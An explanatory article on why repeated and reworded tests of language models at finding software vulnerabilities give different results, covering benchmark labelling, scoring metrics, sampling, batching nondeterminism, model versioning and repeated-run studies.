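# Run-to-run variation and prompt sensitivity in testing language models on finding software vulnerabilities

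## How models are tested on finding vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to crash the program, read private data or take over the machine it runs on. Developers look for these flaws by reading code and running analysis tools on it. Increasingly, they also give the code to a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text and code that responds to written instructions with text. To test how well this works, researchers give a model code whose flaws they already know and count how often it identifies them correctly.

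The number of vulnerabilities a model finds in a test depends on run-to-run variation and prompt sensitivity as well as the model's skill. Run-to-run variation, or non-determinism, means differences in output between runs (complete executions of a test) with identical inputs and settings. For example, asking a model twice whether the same piece of code is safe may produce opposite answers. Prompt sensitivity means a change in the answers or the score when the instructions change but the code and the task do not. If one model finds 60% of the flaws and another finds 55%, the gap might reflect a difference between the models, or it might result from chance variation in a single run and the wording of a single prompt.

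The prompt is everything the model receives, including instructions, code and any reference material. The model processes it as tokens, which are chunks of text, typically a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. It generates its answer one token at a time. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once.

### One flaw, four tasks

A small bug in feh, an image viewer for Linux desktops, illustrates what a model may have to produce. The function `enl_ipc_get` receives a message from the desktop's window manager in pieces of up to 12 characters, appends each piece to a string, and keeps the string's length in a variable called `len`. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the programmer had declared `len` as an "unsigned short", a number type with a maximum of 65,535.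 If `len` is 65,530 and 12 more characters arrive, the sum should be 65,542, but the variable wraps round to 6. The function then requests 7 bytes of memory for a string of more than 65,000 characters and writes the new piece beyond those 7 bytes, overwriting whatever is there. The fix is to give `len` a larger type. According to *CVE-2017-7875 Detail* (NVD, 2017), the bug's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could trigger it by posing as the window manager.

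The most common task is to decide whether a single function is vulnerable. To get the correct answers, researchers search the project's history for the commit (the recorded change) that fixed a known flaw, then label the function "vulnerable" as it stood before the commit and "safe" as it stood after. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, point out that this method also labels harmless neighbouring functions "vulnerable" if the same commit tidied them up. More fundamentally, they worry that the task "may be asking an impossible question", since whether a function is safe often depends on what the rest of the program does before and after calling it.

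A second task is to name the type of flaw, which involves two catalogues, CVE and CWE. A CVE is one vulnerability in one product, such as the feh bug, CVE-2017-7875. The CVE Program's *Terminology* page describes a CVE ID as an identifier for a specific vulnerability, so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same one. A CWE is a type of weakness that can occur in many products. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* entry gives as examples CWE-787, writing outside the bounds of a piece of memory, and CWE-89, SQL injection, in which text typed by a user runs as a database command.

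A vulnerability often has several correct CWE labels. INCIBE's *CVE-2017-7875* (2017), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the feh bug under CWE-787, out-of-bounds write. Nemec (2017), at the software company Red Hat, logged the same bug in *Bug 1444076 (CVE-2017-7875)* under the title "Integer overflow", which is CWE-190. Both are correct, since the overflow causes the write. The sequence also has its own label, CWE-680, "Integer Overflow to Buffer Overflow", which the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from MITRE, the organisation that maintains the CWE list, gives as an example of a chain common enough to have its own entry. The list also has levels of generality, from "pillars" through classes and bases to "variants", so a model's answer can be correct but less specific than the answer key. Whoever scores the test has to decide which of these answers to accept.

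Testing whether a model can locate the faulty lines raises a similar difficulty. The usual answer key is again the fixing commit. *Learning to Focus* (2025), for example, trains a component to pick out suspicious regions of code, using the lines a fix changed as labels. In feh, the fix changed the declaration of `len`, near the top of the function, but the wrap-around, the undersized memory request and the stray write all happen several lines further down. A model that points to the stray write has found where the damage occurs, but a strict comparison with the commit would mark it wrong.

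The fourth task is the closest to what a security team would want. The model works as an agent, which means it runs in a loop and can open files and run searches. It receives a whole project and writes a report on what it finds. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) sets this kind of task with plugins for the website software WordPress, and treats model choice, prompt design and consistency of results as three separate questions. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real project, so the usual measure is the detection rate, which is the share of known vulnerabilities that the model correctly reports, or the share of trials on them in which it does so. Someone has to check any finding that matches no known flaw, because it might be a false alarm or a discovery.

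### From prompt to grade

Back to the single function, and to what happens between the code and the score.

The tester first picks a model and its settings. A name such as GPT-4o covers several snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions that may behave differently. One setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of each token is. Li and colleagues set it to 0 for all their models. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues set it to 0.1 and cut answers off at 512 tokens in *To Err Is Machine* (2024).

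Prompts also differ in wording and in how much information they give the model. One of Steenhoek and colleagues' prompts reads "Is the following function buggy? Please answer Yes or No." Another asks whether the function contains one of a fixed list of bug types. Li and colleagues wrote a much longer prompt that describes several CWEs, including the correct one, and marks the lines relevant to the flaw with a comment. It instructs the model to consider only those lines and to give a step-by-step analysis ending in HAS_VUL or NO_VUL. All of these count as vulnerability detection in the literature, although the long prompt gives away much of the answer.

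The tester also decides how much code to supply. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the repaired feh function on its own. GPT-4o answered HAS_VUL, on the grounds that the function gets its memory from a helper called `erealloc`, which might fail and return nothing. The correct answer was NO_VUL, because feh's `erealloc` shuts the program down when it fails, but the code for `erealloc` was not in the prompt. Li and colleagues blame the test for this error and not the model, which seems right, at least where the only permitted answers are yes and no. Supplying the missing code makes the prompt longer, and it may then not fit in some models' context windows. In Li and colleagues' dataset the functions average 1,574 tokens and the surrounding code 13,249, while the models that Steenhoek and colleagues tested had context windows ranging from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000.

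Some systems add retrieved documents to the prompt, such as past vulnerabilities that a search step ranks as similar to the code being tested. One such search, with the feh function as the query, returned the patch for an integer overflow in a function that reads device descriptors (CVE-2020-11039). A different collection or search method would have put a different document in the prompt.

The last step is scoring the answer. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the vulnerable version of the feh function, this time with the helper code included, and it correctly answered HAS_VUL. But the reason it gave was that the incoming message might be shorter than 12 characters, which has nothing to do with `len`, and the program takes the length of the message for granted. A scorer that checks only the verdict would count this answer as correct. Li and colleagues instead have a second model judge the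 explanation against the CVE description and the text of the fix, and they count the answer as a miss if the explanation misses the real flaw. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds the same rule into its definition of the task, so a model passes only if it gets both the verdict and the root cause right.

On repaired code, the rule can raise a model's score. In the more lenient of Li and colleagues' two scoring modes, a model that raises an unrelated complaint about a patched function gets credit for clearing it, because it did not report the flaw that was fixed. Under this rule, the same two answers from GPT-4o would each get the opposite grade. The false alarm about `erealloc` would count as a correct clearance, and the lucky hit on the vulnerable version would count as a miss.

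### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a set of functions from real C and C++ projects, to replace older collections with poor labels. They merged four of those collections, removed duplicates, and labelled a function "vulnerable" only if it was the only function the fix changed or if the NVD description pointed to it. PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. It pairs 5,480 of the vulnerable functions with their patched versions, which share at least 80% of their text. When they checked samples by hand, 86% of the labels based on the only-function-changed rule were correct, as were 92% of those based on NVD descriptions, compared with 25% to 60% in the older automatically labelled sets. Even a flawless detector would therefore lose points on the remaining wrong labels. Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, call PrimeVul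 the de facto benchmark for this kind of work and use its pairs as their common test.

### What the scores measure

Every verdict on a function falls into one of four boxes. A true positive (TP) is a vulnerable function that the model flags, a false positive (FP) a safe function that it flags, a false negative (FN) a vulnerable function that it clears, and a true negative (TN) a safe function that it clears. The usual scores come from counting them:

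- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are justified
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless when flaws are rare. PrimeVul's test portion has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones, so a program that always answers "safe" is 97.3% accurate. None of the five open models that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned beat that figure. Steenhoek and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the share correct among vulnerable functions and the share correct among safe ones. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure.

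F1 has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when a model raises many false alarms. For example, a model might label every function vulnerable in a test set of 100 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its patched version. It would produce 100 true positives, 100 false positives and no false negatives. Precision is 100/200 = 0.5, recall is 100/100 = 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. That score would pass for a respectable result in this field, even though the model did not distinguish any vulnerable function from its patched version.

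Pairwise accuracy exposes this. It gives credit for a pair only if the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs with the vulnerable version flagged and the patched version cleared) / (all pairs)

The model that always answers "vulnerable" scores 0. Ding and colleagues also record whether a model fails the other pairs by flagging both versions, clearing both, or getting the two verdicts the wrong way round. One can calculate the other scores for GPT-4, released in 2023, from their published shares and compare them with those of three procedures that involve no understanding.

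| Answers on balanced pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "vulnerable" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always "safe" | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 with two worked examples, as Ding and colleagues tested it | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

GPT-4 scored higher than a coin flip on F1 but far lower on pairwise accuracy, because it flagged both versions as vulnerable in 72% of pairs. Newer models are much stronger, but a prompt change that only makes them flag more code can still raise their F1 without making them better at recognising flaws.

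### Getting the same result again

A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same setup, and reproducible if another team can recover the published result. ACM, the main professional society in computing, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" for badges issued after May 15, 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), so an older paper may use the two terms the other way round. Under the current rules, listed on sysartifacts' *Badges* page, a paper earns the "Results Reproduced" badge when people other than its authors obtain its main results, partly with materials the authors supplied. A test that is repeatable in one laboratory can still fail to be reproducible if the write-up leaves out a setting or, as Kaniewski and colleagues warn, if the company behind the model changes or withdraws it.

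Repeated runs can produce the same overall score but different verdicts on individual test cases. Suppose a model judges 100 functions twice and gets 60 right each time. The two sets of 60 might share as few as 20 functions, in which case 80 verdicts changed between runs, 40 from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. That may be tolerable for ranking models on average performance, but a developer who wants to know whether one particular function is safe may get a different answer on each run. The unanimity rate, the share of test cases on which all repeated runs give the same verdict, measures this instability. It doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right, so a model that calls everything vulnerable has a unanimity rate of 100%.

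## Why identical requests get different answers

For each token of its answer, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. This choice normally involves chance, which is the most obvious reason two runs differ. The scores can also shift slightly between runs, and the provider may have changed the model since the previous run.

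### Sampling

The conversion from scores to probabilities uses a formula known as softmax:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / (exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + … + exp(sₙ / T))

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is the temperature. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the scores, so more of the probability goes to the highest-scoring token.

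Suppose a model has to answer whether a function is vulnerable, and only two tokens have scores high enough to matter, "Yes" at 2.0 and "No" at 1.6. At temperature 1, the probability of "Yes" is exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.6)) = 7.39 / 12.34, or 0.60. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 changes the scores to 10 and 8 and raises the probability to 0.88, but the chance that ten runs all return "Yes" is still only 0.88^10, or about 28%. At 0.1, the setting that Steenhoek and colleagues used, a single run returns "Yes" 98% of the time, and ten runs all do so about 83% of the time.

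The scores are 2.0 and 1.6 at both temperatures, so the model is no more confident in its answer at 0.1 than at 1. The lower temperature only makes it choose the higher-scoring answer more often. Temperature hardly matters when the scores are far apart. With a gap of 4 instead of 0.4, "Yes" would already have a probability of 0.98 at temperature 1.

At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead uses greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest score.

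Many tests let the model write an analysis before its verdict, so it samples hundreds of tokens instead of one. If every token had a 99.9% chance of matching the previous run, a 1,000-token analysis would repeat word for word in only 37% of runs. Most of the differences would be harmless, such as a synonym, but occasionally one would determine whether the model examines the variable that overflows.

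Besides temperature, many services offer a setting called top-p, which restricts the draw to the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to p. Google gives the example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, the model can pick either of the first two and never the third. In the "Yes" and "No" case at temperature 0.2, a top-p of 0.95 changes nothing, because "Yes" alone reaches only 0.88 and "No" stays in the draw. A top-p of 0.8 would remove "No" and make every run agree. (Top-k is cruder and keeps a fixed number of tokens.)

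A seed is the starting number for the formula that generates the "random" numbers. The same seed produces the same sequence, so in principle even a run at temperature 1 is repeatable. But the seed doesn't fix the probabilities, which also have to stay the same. A draw of 0.5986 selects "Yes" if the probability of "Yes" is 0.5987, but "No" if it is 0.5985. Google therefore promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the seed is fixed.

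### Why temperature zero is not enough

The probabilities can shift because computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and it runs on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The software splits each long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the results.

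A 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation to changes in server load, which affect answers on GPUs and other kinds of chip. It rejects what was long the usual explanation, that the pieces of a calculation finish in an unpredictable order, because running a language model rarely involves any operation whose result depends on which piece finishes first. The forum post summarises the article, and the developer Simon Willison quotes its central passage.

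Server load affects the arithmetic through batching. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes requests that arrive at about the same time as a batch, and the size of the batch changes from moment to moment. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPU software chooses how to divide its sums according to the size of the job. In a small batch, it may split each sum into more pieces to use the whole chip. The number of other customers' requests in the batch, though not their content, can therefore change the order in which the software adds up the numbers for a given request.

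Sending the same prompt again can itself change the arithmetic. Servers often cache the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same text comes back. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists this reuse among the things that regroup the additions. So the first run of a test may calculate the whole prompt from scratch, while the second starts from the cache and produces slightly different scores.

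These differences are usually far too small to change the output. They can change it when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, because greedy decoding always picks the more likely one. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can lead to a different sentence and eventually a different argument. Gond and colleagues measured this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again in changing batches, with 512 tokens of output each time. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first mismatch, though, most pairs had almost no tokens in common at the same positions.

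The text of a response can change without changing the final answer. Xin and colleagues gave two larger open models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, under three loads: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems but the answer changed on only 33, or 2.5%. With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Each model's overall accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points, because the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

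### Hosted models at "deterministic" settings

The variation can be much larger. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five models through commercial services: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B. They set the temperature to 0 and top-p to 1, fixed the seed, and ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on all eight.

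GPT-4o's consistency varied with the task. It gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of 250 questions about whether a series of directions leads back to the start, although only 46% of the responses matched character for character. On 100 college mathematics questions, it gave the same answer in every run to only 50. It got 88 of the 100 right at least once but only 44 right every time, so 6 of the 50 consistent answers were wrong. Mixtral got 75 of the mathematics questions right at least once and 3 right every time.

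These figures are much worse than Xin and colleagues' 2.5%, probably in part because the questions were harder for the models. The models in Xin and colleagues' test got about 94% of the problems right, so few of their answers can have been near-ties. Mixtral's median accuracy in college mathematics was 31.5%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. A model that is nearly guessing has many near-ties, so tiny rounding differences can flip a large share of its answers. In Atil and colleagues' tests with worked examples in the prompt, more accurate results also tended to be more stable, and longer outputs tended to be less stable. Vulnerability detection combines hard questions with long answers, so it is likely to be among the less stable tasks. The next section gives the measured rates.

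Batching is probably not the whole explanation. Atil and colleagues could not see the servers behind the services, so they could only speculate about the cause. Two of their results indirectly support batching. The smaller Llama model gave identical results on their own GPUs with the usual speed-ups switched off. A version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned also varied less than the standard one, perhaps because no other customers were using it. Neither result rules out that a service sometimes sent the requests to differently configured machines, or that the program extracting the answers added errors.

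### Deterministic inference and its cost

The simplest remedy, used in the local Llama test, is to avoid batching, but this is very slow for a test with thousands of functions. The alternative is to make the calculation batch-invariant, which *CoRun* (2026) defines as giving a request the same output regardless of its position in the batch or what else the batch contains. Thinking Machines Lab did this by writing GPU routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving open models, now have modes built on the same principle.

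Fixing the order of arithmetic operations means giving up the optimizations that make batching fast. Gond and colleagues found that the batch-invariant matrix multiplication routine peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 trillion for the standard one. They also ran 11 requests at once in SGLang, which produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one request required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the rate fell to about 415.

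LLM-42 generates text normally and then checks it. Every 32 to 64 tokens, it recalculates the passage in a batch of fixed shape, and if a token comes out differently, it discards the text from there on and starts again. More than half of the requests never need a restart, and the system skips the check for requests that don't require determinism.

Two systems from November 2026 have reduced the slowdown from deterministic execution much further. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines already add in a consistent order, and that results vary because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of routine in advance. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal mode, whereas the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch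 constant, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time in vLLM, where the built-in deterministic mode more than doubled it.

With an overhead that small, someone testing an open model on their own machines has little reason to accept variation from batching. Few, if any, published vulnerability tests have probably used either system yet. Seeds still need some care in a deterministic mode. Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs from SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 of their checks in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

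These measures have two limits. First, Detent's outputs match only on one deployment with one set of fixed choices, and splitting the model across a different number of GPUs can change them. Second, accidents of rounding still settle near-ties on a deterministic server. They settle them the same way every time, so ten identical verdicts from such a server contain no more information than one.

### Agents

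An agent goes through this process many times in a single run. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the output to the prompt, and the model continues from there. If two runs differ in one early command, their prompts differ from then on, so even a deterministic server can give different answers to the later requests.

An agent looking through feh, the image viewer from the previous section, might read `enl_ipc_get` in one run and then open the file that defines the helper `erealloc`, which rules out the false alarm that GPT-4o raised when it saw only the function. In another run, it might go straight to the code that calls `enl_ipc_get`, never see the helper, and report that false alarm. The two reports might differ because of a single token, the first in the name of the file the agent opens after reading `enl_ipc_get`.

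Small differences also accumulate. If each command has a 98% chance of matching the one in the previous run, a 50-command run will match throughout only 36% of the time. This overstates the problem somewhat, since an agent that takes a detour may still open the important file a few steps later and reach the same conclusion. A detour does more harm when the agent uses up its limited number of steps in the wrong part of the project.

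Timing may add to the variation. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can keep working while a slow tool runs and use the result when it arrives. In OpenAI's service for running agents, the step that condenses a long conversation now runs in the background by default. With either feature, the model's input at a given moment could depend on how fast another machine runs. Developers can turn off background condensing, and probably should for repeated tests.

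### A changed model behind the same name

Everything so far assumes that the model stays the same, which customers of a hosted service can't check for themselves. The model name they put in a request sometimes refers to different versions over time. OpenAI offers the model behind ChatGPT as "chat-latest", and it moved that name to a new snapshot in June, August, October and November 2026. A team that ran a test in September and repeated it in December with the same code would have tested two different models.

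Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) call this problem model ambiguity in *Chasing Shadows*. They found it in more than a fifth of the 72 papers they reviewed on language models and security, all from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. In their own experiments, the choice of snapshot significantly changed precision and recall. It also affected how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules. Repeating a test on a single snapshot can't reveal these differences.

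A model's behavior can change even when its specific name stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept the models' names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The bug should not have affected tests on code, but a similar fix to text processing would affect them.

A fixed snapshot solves the problem only until its provider retires it. One snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a name ending in its date, 20250929. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) set its retirement for November 30, 2026, fourteen months later. After that, nobody outside the company can rerun a test on it.

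The weights of an open model, the numbers it learns in training, don't disappear in this way, but they may be quantized, which means stored with fewer digits to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. The rounding shifts the scores, and Evertz and colleagues found that the level of quantization, like the snapshot, can noticeably change precision and recall. Unlike the effects of batching, this shift is the same in every run. A team using a 4-bit copy might therefore get consistent results and still fail to match a paper that used the 16-bit original under the same name. A later section covers how to record the exact version as a precaution.

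Sometimes a different model answers because the customer has allowed it. Claude Fable 5.2 has safety filters that can decline a request, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes an optional setting that passes many declined requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. With that setting on, a test of Fable 5.2 could include some answers from an older model, and the mixture could change between runs if the filters give inconsistent results on borderline requests.

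### Which models still accept a temperature or a seed

Careful testers, such as Li and colleagues, used to set the temperature to zero as a standard first step, but this is no longer possible on many current models. The restriction goes back at least to 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 mini. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an error message from a request for temperature 0.2, which stated that the model supported only the default value of 1.

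The table covers some newer models and a few older ones. It draws on the Anthropic documents, OpenAI's changelog and *Using GPT-6*, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, and Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Content generation parameters*.

| Model | Can the tester choose the temperature? | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | OpenAI |
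| Claude Fable 5.2 | No, and some values cause an error | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon's cloud | Only 1.0 | AWS |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (older) | Yes | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No, the service ignores the value | Google |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (older) | Yes, sample code sets it to 0 and the seed to 5 | Google |

Google's way of refusing a setting seems the most likely to cause mistakes, because the request still runs without an error. Researchers who run a program written for an earlier Gemini model on Gemini 3.6 Flash may report in good faith that they tested at temperature zero. An error message would alert them to the problem. Google now tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests to its newer Flash and Flash-Lite models.

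With GPT-6 Sol and Luna, a tester can still set the temperature to zero by turning off reasoning, the working-out the model does before it answers. For most purposes this isn't worth doing, because the test would then measure a weaker system than the one people use to look for vulnerabilities. People who run open models on their own servers can still set both the temperature and the seed.

At temperature 1, the function with scores of 2.0 and 1.6 would get ten "Yes" verdicts in a row less than 1% of the time. A reasoning model may well have a wider gap between the two scores by the time it reaches its verdict, but sampling has already affected the reasoning by then. Some services used to report token probabilities with the answer, so testers could tell from a single run whether a verdict was close. OpenAI doesn't offer that for GPT-6 Astra either, so testers have to send the request repeatedly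 and count the verdicts.

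## How far repeated vulnerability scans disagree

Several teams have run the same vulnerability test repeatedly. Overall scores often stay within a few percentage points from run to run, but which flaws the models find varies much more.

### Ten runs on one program

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of how consistently models such as GPT-4 answer repeated requests. They used four short programs: a C program with an out-of-bounds write, a Python program with a SQL injection, and the patched version of each. They asked about each program with six different prompts and sent every request ten times. They counted a model as consistent if it gave the same yes-or-no answer all ten times, right or wrong.

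The C program replaces certain characters in a text with longer codes. It accepts at most 31 characters and reserves 129 bytes for the output, on the assumption that no character expands to more than four characters. An ampersand expands to five, so 31 ampersands produce 155 characters and the program writes past the end of the reserved memory.

At temperature 0.2, the recommended setting at the time, every model changed its answer on at least one test. At temperature zero, three of the five best models were fully consistent, but GPT-4 was not. The table shows how many times in ten GPT-4 found the flaw in the C program.

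| Temperature | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

GPT-4 found the flaw in 20 of 60 runs at temperature 0.2 and in 18 of 60 at temperature zero. The same four prompts produced mixed answers at both settings. A tester who tried prompt 2 once at temperature zero had a one in five chance of concluding that GPT-4 could not find this flaw. GPT-4 was much more consistent on the patched version, which it correctly cleared in 59 of 60 runs at temperature zero.

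The three consistent models were no more useful. On the C program at temperature zero, GPT-3.5, Code Llama 34B and a coding version of Google's PaLM 2 gave the vulnerable and patched versions the same verdict in all ten runs of each prompt.

Ullah and colleagues also tried six temperatures between 0 and 1 on harder programs, with a single prompt, and found no general trend in accuracy. On one of the C programs, GPT-3.5 went from 0 correct answers out of 10 at temperature 0 to 8 at temperature 1. The chat version of PaLM 2 got 10 right at temperature 0, 2 at 0.2 and none at 0.25, then went back up to 4 at the higher settings. GPT-4 was right every time. They used temperature 0 for the rest of their tests because it gave the most consistent answers, but consistent answers can be wrong every time, as GPT-3.5's were on this program.

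### The same score from different answers

Those models are out of date, and four short programs can't show how often the problem arises in practice. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, the WordPress plugin study mentioned earlier, tested newer models as agents on real software.

The researchers chose four plugins, each with one publicly known vulnerability. FormGent lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder (path traversal). Popup Builder Block is open to SQL injection, and W3 Total Cache lets an attacker run commands on the server. Responsive Lightbox lets an attacker leave a comment containing a script that runs in other people's browsers (stored cross-site scripting). Six models searched each plugin three times with each of five prompts, producing 360 reports. Two of the researchers checked every report and gave credit only if the type of flaw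 and its place in the plugin matched the public record.

Each model therefore had 20 cases per run (four plugins times five prompts), so one case accounts for five percentage points. The first four columns of figures below are the published detection rates and unanimity rates. The last two are calculated from those rates, as explained after the table.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Unanimity, all 20 cases | Unanimity without Responsive Lightbox | Expected from a weighted coin |
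|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 50% | 50% | 45% | 95% | 93% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 50% | 45% | 85% | 80% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 75% | 67% | 61% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 75% | 67% | 31% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35% | 30% | 45% | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Qwen 3.5 has the steadiest score in the table, finding exactly 7 of 20 flaws in every run. But its results agreed across the three runs in only 10 of the 20 cases. In the other 10, it found the flaw once or twice. Those 10 cases account for at least 10 of its 21 detections, which leaves at most 11 for the flaws it found every time. Each of those flaws accounts for three detections, so there were at most three of them, not the seven that a reader might assume from three scores of 35%.

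The total stayed the same across the three runs mostly by luck. If each of the 10 unstable cases had been a fair coin flip, the three totals would have matched only about 4% of the time.

MiniMax M2.5 had half as many unstable cases, but its score ranged from 35% to 60%. That 25-point gap equals five cases, and the model had only five unstable ones, so it must have missed all of them in run 2 and found all of them in run 3. If each unstable case were an independent coin flip in each run, one run would miss all five and another would find all five about 2% of the time. Something may have affected a whole run, but one such coincidence is weak evidence of that because the study tested six models.

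Some of the variation measured in the commercial models might be due to the providers changing the models between runs, rather than to chance. The researchers used basic subscriptions, whose usage limits forced them to spread the tests over several weeks.

### Are the verdicts coin flips?

On these figures, the WordPress researchers are too harsh in describing the results of every model except Gemini as "comparable to a coin flip". Three fair coins all land the same way 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), while even the two Qwen models were unanimous 50% of the time.

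However, no model found the Responsive Lightbox flaw in any of the 90 attempts, so five of each model's unanimous cases were failures to find it. Without those cases, the Qwen models were unanimous in 5 of 15, or 33%.

A fair coin is also the wrong standard for a model that finds most of the flaws, because frequent success produces agreement by itself. It makes more sense to compare each model with a coin weighted to match its own detection rate. If a model finds the flaw with probability p in every case, three runs agree with this probability:

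p³ + (1 − p)³

Qwen 3.5 made 21 detections in 45 attempts on the other three plugins, so p is 0.47 and the formula gives 25%, or about 4 unanimous cases out of 15. Qwen 3.5 had 5. The coin-flip description is about right for the two Qwen models but wrong for GPT-5.4 and MiniMax, whose runs were unanimous more than twice as often as weighted coin flips would be.

Claude Opus 4.6 detected the flaw in 38 of 45 attempts. Three flips of a coin weighted to match that rate would all agree 61% of the time, close to the 67% of cases in which Claude's three runs agreed. These totals are possible only if Claude found the flaw at least once in all 15 cases, so its misses were spread over several cases. A user who combined its three reports would have had every flaw except the one in Responsive Lightbox.

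More runs would probably not have helped find that flaw. The plugin first escapes the attacker's text, which makes it harmless, but then edits the escaped text, which makes it dangerous again. The researchers read the models' reasoning logs and found that models examining this code concluded the escaping made it safe. The flaw also requires an option that is off by default, which may have led some models to skip the code.

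### Known flaws and extra reports

The reports on the WordPress plugins contained more than 1,600 findings, but the researchers tracked only the four known flaws from run to run. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tracked everything the models reported. They work for Snyk, which sells Snyk Code, a scanner that applies fixed rules and gives the same output every time. They used Snyk Code's findings as the answer key, so it scores 100% by construction. They acknowledge this circularity, and Snyk (2026) describes such a leaderboard as "self-referential" in its announcement of the study. Tal, Kloos and colleagues also recommend combining language models with this kind of scanner, which suits Snyk commercially.

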